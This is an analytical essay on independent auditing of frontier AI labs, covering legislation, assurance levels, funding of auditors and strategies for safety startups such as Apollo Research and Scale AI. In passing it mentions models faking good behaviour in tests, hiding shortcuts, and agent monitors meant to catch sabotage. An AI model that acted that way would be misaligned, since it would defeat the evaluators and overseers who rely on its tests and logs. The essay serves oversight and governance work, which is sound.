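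A verifier's findings matter only if someone can act on them. Violating the bill's reporting duties carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and helped to draft the bill, wants the government to have more power to make labs fix weaknesses early. Fathom suggests that, under the version introduced in July, the government could not push a lab to act until a catastrophe was imminent. This is a serious gap, because a verifier will often find problems long before it can show that a catastrophe is imminent.

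Some labs support compulsory audits. CNBC reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told one of the sponsors in September that the company backed the IVO provision. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* also covered the endorsement. OpenAI may want better oversight, but it may also prefer one federal system to many state laws, or expect the costs to burden its smaller rivals more.

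The bill has made little formal progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it went to two House committees on the day it was introduced and lists nothing after that. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would also make audits cover recursive self-improvement, where AI does most of the work of building its own successors. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

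### California and the White House Accord

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on independent auditing in September 2026. SB 813 sets up what CNBC quotes as a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed both. The registry doesn't oblige labs to hire listed auditors, so AB 1405 may do more to define the profession than to create work for it. Being listed could still help a new startup, because buyers would have an official place to find it.

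A federal law could remove some of this demand. Section 9(b) of the July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast. Trahan's November version would let stricter state laws stand. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using IVOs. Startups preparing for state audits therefore have to guess which version of a federal bill might pass and what each state will do.

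The White House Accord took effect much more quickly because it has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. It encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and President Trump called it "morally binding". Each company can choose its own auditor, agree on the fee and decide what the auditor sees. OpenAI has linked its embedded assessments to the Accord, so the Accord may already have led to some work for evaluators. But a company that ignored the Accord would risk only embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

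| Rule | Who needs an assessment | Who chooses and pays | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it, for their riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer chooses and normally pays | In use; signing is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers, every year; very large developers, continuously | The developer, but very large ones must use a licensed verifier | Not law; a sponsor is rewriting it |
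| White House Accord | The six companies that signed it | Each company decides | In use; nobody can enforce it |

None of these rules would stop a lab from replacing an auditor it disliked, although a licensing system would limit its choice of replacements.

### Separating payment from choice

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in July 2025, top companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and regularly rotate assessors between labs. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

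Under this system, a lab would have no contract with its assessor, so it couldn't punish the assessor by cancelling one. But the labs might still influence the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum should provide the first money, and the Forum's report on outside assessments leaves developers to decide when to involve assessors and how deeply. If contributions were voluntary, a lab could also threaten to stop paying after a harsh report. A compulsory levy would solve this problem, but it would require a law.

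A public body could go further and assign auditors to labs by lottery from a list of qualified firms. The Gujarat experiment tested a similar system, so this idea has better evidence than the other proposals.

A lottery would be harder to run for AI because so few people are qualified. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialist nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. If five organisations were on the list, the lottery might send biosafety experts to examine a lab's monitoring of its coding agents. The public body could match firms to problems first and draw lots only when several were suitable. Frequent rotation would also slow audits, since a new team may need weeks to understand a lab's systems.

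Licensing is the least disruptive option and the one closest to becoming law. Fathom argues that competing verifiers will keep improving their methods, and that the government can revoke the licence of any whose work fails in practice. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers that depended on labs for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". He is right about the danger, but a licence may not prevent it, since Gujarat's auditors were dishonest even though they could lose their certificates.

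It will also be hard to tell when a verifier's work has failed. A lab could go five years without a catastrophe because its verifier was excellent or because the lab was lucky. A regulator would need to repeat some of the assessments itself or pay someone else to do so, which would create a further market for safety startups. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, which can inspect an auditor's work even when none of the auditor's clients has failed.

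### Four levels of assurance

The independence an auditor needs also depends on how much others will rely on its conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The auditor accepts much of what the company tells it at the lower levels, but at the highest level it assumes the company may be trying to deceive it.

| Level | Work and access | Independence required | Estimated cost |
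|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months with one system, mostly through an API | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, company records and staff | Waiting periods between jobs, income from varied sources, published terms of engagement | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Stricter financial disclosure, and payment from someone other than the lab | Several million dollars a year |
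| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including unannounced inspections and tests of hardware | Several separately selected teams that share no dependencies, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When AVERI published the framework in January 2026, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but it thought that, with early investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls its cost estimates very uncertain.

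The levels differ in what an auditor can detect. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no sign of a dangerous ability in three weeks of tests, but could easily miss a second model that the lab kept secret. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the lab's tests and check whether the lab had followed its release procedure, though a lab could still hide a training run. An AAL-3 auditor could account for the lab's computing power and would probably notice a large undisclosed run. AAL-4 is meant for situations such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which neither side would take the other's word.

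Today's embedded evaluations don't fit neatly into one level. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but Apollo can't speak freely to staff across the company. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which meets the most important condition for AAL-3, but Anthropic still withholds details of model architecture, so METR doesn't have full access.

The payment condition at AAL-3 may be harder to meet than it looks, because better software can help an auditor search a lab's records but can't fund the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists insurers, regulators, large customers and an industry levy as possible payers, but doesn't choose between them because there is so little evidence. It calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards an alternative to the lab paying. The laws and bills above mostly leave the lab as the payer, so an audit could satisfy them and still fall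 short of AAL-3.

### What the rules would change for a startup

Audit laws alone might not create a market large enough for venture investors. Suppose six companies count as very large under the FRONTIER Act and each pays $5 million a year for continuing verification. All the licensed verifiers would then have to share $30 million a year, a fifth of what the single company in the earlier example needed.

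Prices could rise a great deal if verification became as thorough as a financial audit. Koivula and Tlaie describe $10 million to $50 million as roughly comparable to average audit fees in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At $30 million each, the same six labs would spend $180 million a year. But a market of that size would attract big accounting and consulting firms, which already know how to win such contracts and can wait years for a new law.

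Independence rules would also push auditors to find customers other than labs. In other industries, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. An auditor that worked only for labs would need at least seven equally large clients to stay below 15 per cent, and there may not be seven very large developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI may need a higher limit, but also notes that auditors could stay below a limit more easily by working for other kinds of company.

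The same framework would keep auditing strictly separate from consulting and other services. If a startup sells agent-monitoring software to a lab, it shouldn't then certify that the lab's monitoring works. A company like Apollo, which both evaluates models and sells Watcher, might have to choose one role at each lab or split into two businesses. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of independence from the AI industry could be even stricter, depending on how the under secretary interprets it. A verifier might not count as independent if a lab had invested in it, as Anthropic did in Goodfire.

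For auditors, a pooled fund or public assignment would largely remove the choice between labs and governments. A startup could examine labs while the fund or the government paid it, which is probably the best way to get both access and independence. Licensing would only make the choice easier, because the lab would still be the customer and a government would decide which auditors could serve it.

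Startups that sell tools would still face much the same choice. A law can require a lab to let an auditor inspect its training records, but it's unlikely to require the lab to buy a particular interpretability tool. The lab will buy the tool if it helps. An audit that exposes a weakness might lead the lab to buy the tool, though the startup that did the audit would often have to let someone else sell the remedy.

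## Can one company serve labs and others, and in what order?

A safety startup can serve both labs and other customers. It can work for labs first and later sell what it has learned more widely, build a business among deployers first and spend some of the income on frontier work, or set up a separate team for each market from the start. The order matters because the first customer shapes the first product, and the startup brings that customer's contracts and reputation into the next market.

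### Labs first

A startup that sells to labs first sees model failures early. It may learn how a model hides its shortcuts months before a bank uses that model, and so have time to build something the bank will need. The labs' fees also pay for researchers. A small team can win work with one speciality. For example, OpenAI arranged separate outside tests of GPT-5 for long unsupervised work, scheming, planning of laboratory experiments and hacking.

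When the startup approaches other customers, its confidentiality agreements may stop it from using the most valuable things it has learned. A bank comparing models from three labs may also wonder how frank a tester can be about the lab that provides most of its income. The startup can reduce the first problem by getting written permission, before it signs its first contract, to reuse general methods and software. The second problem goes away only when the lab provides a smaller share of the startup's income.

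### The wider market first

White Circle sells software that checks how AI behaves inside other companies' products. According to Fortune's *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (2026), the startup says it has processed more than a billion requests. Its customers include Lovable, whose users build software by describing it to an AI. White Circle argues that companies should enforce their own rules for AI instead of relying on labs' safety tests, so the startup can grow without a lab's permission.

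Customers like these teach a startup what goes wrong in ordinary use and how to run a service that has to stay up. Revenue from them can also fund frontier work. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years of work. At $250,000 a year per specialist, the salaries would cost $500,000. A company with $5 million in sales could fund a similar project without the lab's money by setting aside a tenth of its sales for frontier work.

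That is a modest target for a venture-backed company, so the harder part is probably keeping the promise. In a bad year, the startup could easily cut the frontier team because no paying customer would notice. Labs may also turn the startup down. Anthropic looks for evaluators who understand how a model can fake good behaviour in a test, and the startup's staff may not learn that from three years of filtering chatbot answers.

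Starting with something that sells avoids the trap, described by a commenter on *The case for AGI safety products*, of looking for a product that is both ideal for safety and profitable for a company with no customers. Publishing a research budget could help the founders stick to their original plan.

### Both at once

Separate teams let a company learn from both markets at the same time. Researchers who have studied scheming at a lab can tell the product team what to look for, and the product team can give them records of how agents fail in real companies. Investors can fund the product team while labs and donors fund the research team.

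The conflicts are then permanent. A lab may fear that its secrets will end up in a competing product, while a deployer may worry about its code appearing in a research paper. Another commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who was considering building monitors, pointed out that a realistic example of misalignment might contain a customer's private code. The company's evaluators may also go easy on a lab if its product team needs that lab's models or goodwill.

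A company can forbid the teams from sharing information, but then it loses much of the reason for having both. A better rule would let them share general lessons, such as "monitors do worse when they can't see the agent's messages", but not customers' data or unpublished findings. Someone still has to decide which lessons are general, and customers have to trust that person.

### Apollo Research's change of form

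Apollo has worked for both labs and governments since its early days. The British institute contracted it to develop tests for deception, and it also tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service before release. In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) reported partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and said new ones were beginning with Amazon and Microsoft. Despite its good reputation among labs, it still lacked a secure income. Its leaders spent much of their time raising money, and it was looking for donors who would commit millions of dollars on a recurring basis.

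Apollo then operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that handles money and legal duties for a smaller group. On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. It said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. Hobbhahn gave another reason in *The case for AGI safety products*. He expected an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture investors would provide such sums faster than donors.

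Apollo calls its plan "frontier first". It continues to evaluate labs' models and do research with them. For its product, it gives priority to the companies furthest ahead in building or using AI agents, because their problems are most likely to resemble those of future systems. The order therefore depends more on how advanced a customer is than on whether it is a lab. Apollo plans to adapt the tools for a broader market later.

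A separate product arm builds the agent monitor, Watcher. Donors still fund Apollo's governance work and some of its research, while investors fund the product. The venture firm 50Y led the first investment round, and nine other investors joined, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors offered more than it wanted to take, but did not say how much it raised.

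The change meant that a for-profit company would own research that donors had paid for. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property and paid the nonprofit that amount. It said it had told donors it might change form, and had discussed the possibility publicly since 2023. The nonprofit is supposed to spend its remaining money on the same mission, perhaps by supporting other work on evaluations. This seems fair to the donors, though research with little commercial value in January could later be worth far more.

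The separation between research and product is looser than the announcement might suggest. By May 2026, Apollo Research had put researchers and product developers in the same monitoring team, where each group draws on the other's work. This arrangement helps Apollo learn from customers but offers little protection against commercial pressure. Apollo was also preparing to open an office in Washington, partly to advise on how the government should buy AI, so it now has a third audience to satisfy.

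Apollo Research claims on its home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, that Watcher monitors trillions of tokens (small pieces of text) a month for companies that build agents and for multinational enterprises. The page doesn't name those customers or say how many pay. If the figure is right, Watcher is well past the experimental stage, but the figure doesn't show how much revenue it earns.

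The same page includes praise from two OpenAI leaders, Wojciech Zaremba and Jakub Pachocki. This is not improper, and it may well help Apollo sell to others. But it gives Apollo another reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while assessing its models.

Apollo Research's conflict rules cover some of these pressures. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo asks customers to pay a fair market price and refuses payment that depends on the result. It also refuses investments and unrelated grants from organisations it evaluates, and bars staff with a financial interest in a lab from evaluating it. Apollo published these rules before it launched Watcher, and they do not address selling a product to a lab it also evaluates.

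### What mission seats can and cannot prevent

Apollo also reserved board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and have a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. At the time of the announcement, one of the board's three seats was for a mission director, and Apollo plans to reserve a second if the board grows to six. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the first mission director.

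A mission director can oppose a profitable plan without arguing that it is bad for shareholders. Suppose Apollo's managers wanted to move half of the researchers studying scheming onto a tool for tracking chatbot costs. Kokotajlo could ask what research would stop, vote against the plan and try to persuade another director. If he lost and resigned, donors, labs and future employees would take his departure as a warning that something had gone wrong.

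The mission directors couldn't stop the plan alone if the board decided by simple majority. With one vote out of three or two out of six, they would need one ally to block a proposal. On a board of six, they would need two allies to pass one of their own. Apollo's announcement includes no mention of a veto and doesn't specify who can remove a mission director.

The seats also offer little protection against gradual drift, because most of the decisions that cause it never reach a board. A manager might assign one engineer to a customer's request and then another, until nobody is working on tests for sabotage. A mission director also cannot overrule a lab that withholds records, or find money to pay the researchers if the product fails.

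OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee with a more specific power, which is to delay the release of a model. According to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), committee member Zico Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said it met no resistance. Not For Private Gain campaigns for stronger oversight of OpenAI and still doubts that the company's nonprofit is independent enough, partly because of how it handled the Hugging Face break-in. Even so, Kolter's account suggests that directors can slow a company down when they have a clear right to.

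Apollo could give its mission directors similar rights, such as a veto over a sale to a lab or over cutting research below an agreed share of spending. Apollo said in January that it was working on more safeguards. Investors may not object at first. A commenter from Fulcrum Research, another safety startup, wrote that no investor had cared during its first round that it was a public benefit corporation, and thought the same was true of Theorem Labs. But neither company had yet had to turn down much money for its mission, so investors had little reason to object.

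### Scale AI and its rival customers

Scale AI had far more money than Apollo and a harder conflict of interest to manage. It mainly sold training data to labs, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale had also won a one-year contract with the US defence department to work out how to test the department's language models.

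Scale and the institute agreed to develop tests together, possibly including tests of mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could have Scale test a model once and then decide whether to share the results with governments. Scale said in its announcement that developers could use what they learned to improve a model's performance before release. However, Scale would be testing skills that its own training data was meant to improve, so a customer's good score would also advertise that data.

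The business ran into trouble over a different conflict. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI unit. Google was Scale's largest customer and had planned to spend about $200 million with it that year. Verdict puts Google's 2024 spending at $150 million, about 17 per cent of Scale's $870 million revenue. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), Google decided to leave after news of the deal broke.

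OpenAI left too, though Meta's investment may not have been the main reason. Just after the deal, OpenAI's finance chief said the company intended to keep working with Scale. Within days, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing out the work (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). The spokesperson said Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and OpenAI had started to wind down the relationship earlier because it needed more specialised expertise.

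Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said the company was "unequivocally" independent. But VnExpress' *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* reports that several contractors lost some or all of their work after projects for Meta's rivals paused. Scale later laid off hundreds of people, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*.

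Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). That limits Meta's control over Scale, but it doesn't address the concern that Meta might learn what its rivals were building. Wang was still Scale's chairman in December 2026 while he worked as Meta's chief AI officer, so a rival lab could reasonably hesitate to send Scale its plans.

Scale has since turned further towards deployers and governments. In July 2026 it named Francis deSouza, formerly of Google Cloud, as chief executive. Dina (2026) wrote in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* that Scale's applications business was on course to overtake its data business within 18 months. Scale AI (2026) named the oil company BP and the Mayo Clinic as new customers and said it still supplied data to many of the major labs. Meta is the only lab on Sina Finance's list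 of Scale's customers.

Scale sold data as well as tests, so its losses don't show exactly what would happen to a safety startup. But an interpretability company or embedded evaluator sees secrets at least as sensitive as those a data supplier sees. Apollo's refusal to take investment from labs it evaluates may therefore do more to keep several labs as customers than its mission seats do.

### Vals AI and Gray Swan

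Vals AI serves labs and deployers with the same test results. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that the company had grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and had announced a $40 million funding round in August.

A lab pays Vals partly because deployers read Vals's rankings, and deployers read them because they think the lab can't influence its score. Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop Vals from worrying about losing a lab as a customer. Its work for federal agencies could ease that worry if it brings in enough to replace the lab's fees.

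Gray Swan is another candidate for a mixed strategy. Hobbhahn places it somewhere between red-teaming and computer security in *The case for AGI safety products*. A method for breaking a lab's safeguards can also reveal weaknesses in products built on that lab's model, so a startup in this position can reuse much of its expertise. But if it finds a serious weakness while working for a lab, it has to be careful about when it tells its other customers. They would like to know immediately, but the lab will want to fix the weakness first.

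### Three imagined startups

The best order depends on the product. Three hypothetical new companies each have ten employees and enough money for 18 months. One makes an interpretability tool, one makes an agent monitor and one does audits. Their founders want to reduce the most serious risks and also need to stay in business.

| | Interpretability tool | Agent monitor | Audit firm |
|---|---|---|---|
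| Does it need unreleased models? | Yes, to help during training; open models are enough for early development | No, the customer's agent logs are enough | Yes for labs, no for most deployers |
| Does its value depend on being believed by outsiders? | Very little; researchers can see whether it helps | Partly; customers can run their own tests | Almost entirely |
| How many buyers exist? | About a dozen labs, plus companies that train or run their own models | Thousands of companies that use agents | A few labs, and many deployers that need certificates |
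| Can the customer build it? | Labs often can; most others can't | Labs can, and deployers can build simple versions | No, because a company can't give an independent opinion of itself |
| Does the work transfer to the gravest risks? | Yes, if the tool works on the largest models | Partly; accidents are poor practice for deceit | Partly; checking a lab needs much deeper skills |
| Best first customer | A lab | A company with many agents | Deployers and insurers |

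A startup selling an interpretability tool should begin with a lab because the people training new models can act on its findings at once. It doesn't need the public to trust its findings, so depending on the lab does it less harm than it would an auditor. The contract should let the startup work for other labs, and the startup should refuse a large investment from any lab. Goodfire has stayed free to work for other labs while working inside OpenAI.

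If labs could soon do the same work themselves, perhaps with automated researchers, the startup should instead begin with companies that run open models and lack teams that can do it. To replace a lab contract worth $4 million a year, it would need 40 of these companies paying $100,000 each. The startup would have less influence over frontier training, but it might still be in business in three years.

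A software company with hundreds of coding agents is a better first customer for an agent monitor than a lab. Its logs contain the failures the startup needs to study, and Apollo Research asked for partners with such logs when it began building its monitor. But the startup has to move quickly. Bratton's *‘Guardian’ Apps Aim to Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* reports that large firms such as ServiceNow are building monitors too, and that these products can be laborious to set up. A monitor that a security team can install in an afternoon would have an advantage.

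This answer depends on whether working for deployers also makes the monitor better at catching sabotage. Suppose that after a year the monitor catches twice as many accidental deletions as before but no more of the planted attempts at sabotage. The founders would then have a reasonable business that does little about the risks they care about most. They should move to monitoring agents inside labs, even for less money, or admit that the company's purpose has changed. If the sabotage scores rise too, the founders can stay with deployers for longer and offer the improved monitor to labs later.

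The audit firm should build up income outside the labs before it audits one. Suppose it charges a lab $1 million and wants no client to provide more than 15 per cent of its revenue, a common warning level in other industries. It then needs total revenue of about $6.7 million, including about $5.7 million from other clients. At $60,000 per deployer audit, that means 95 audits a year. If each audit takes two people three weeks, the firm needs about 12 full-time auditors, which is more than its entire staff. It would probably have to grow for a year or two before it could take on a lab safely.

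Illinois will require frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and to publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A firm that starts with deployers and insurers now could have a record of honest audits by then. It might also have less trouble getting access to labs' models. In a pilot by AVERI, an evaluator could test a Google model without showing Google the test questions.

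If a public body or pooled fund chose and paid the auditors, the firm could reverse the order and start with labs. It would no longer need 95 smaller clients to keep its judgement independent. It would still need people who know how to examine a frontier lab, and auditing banks' chatbots may be a slow way to train them.
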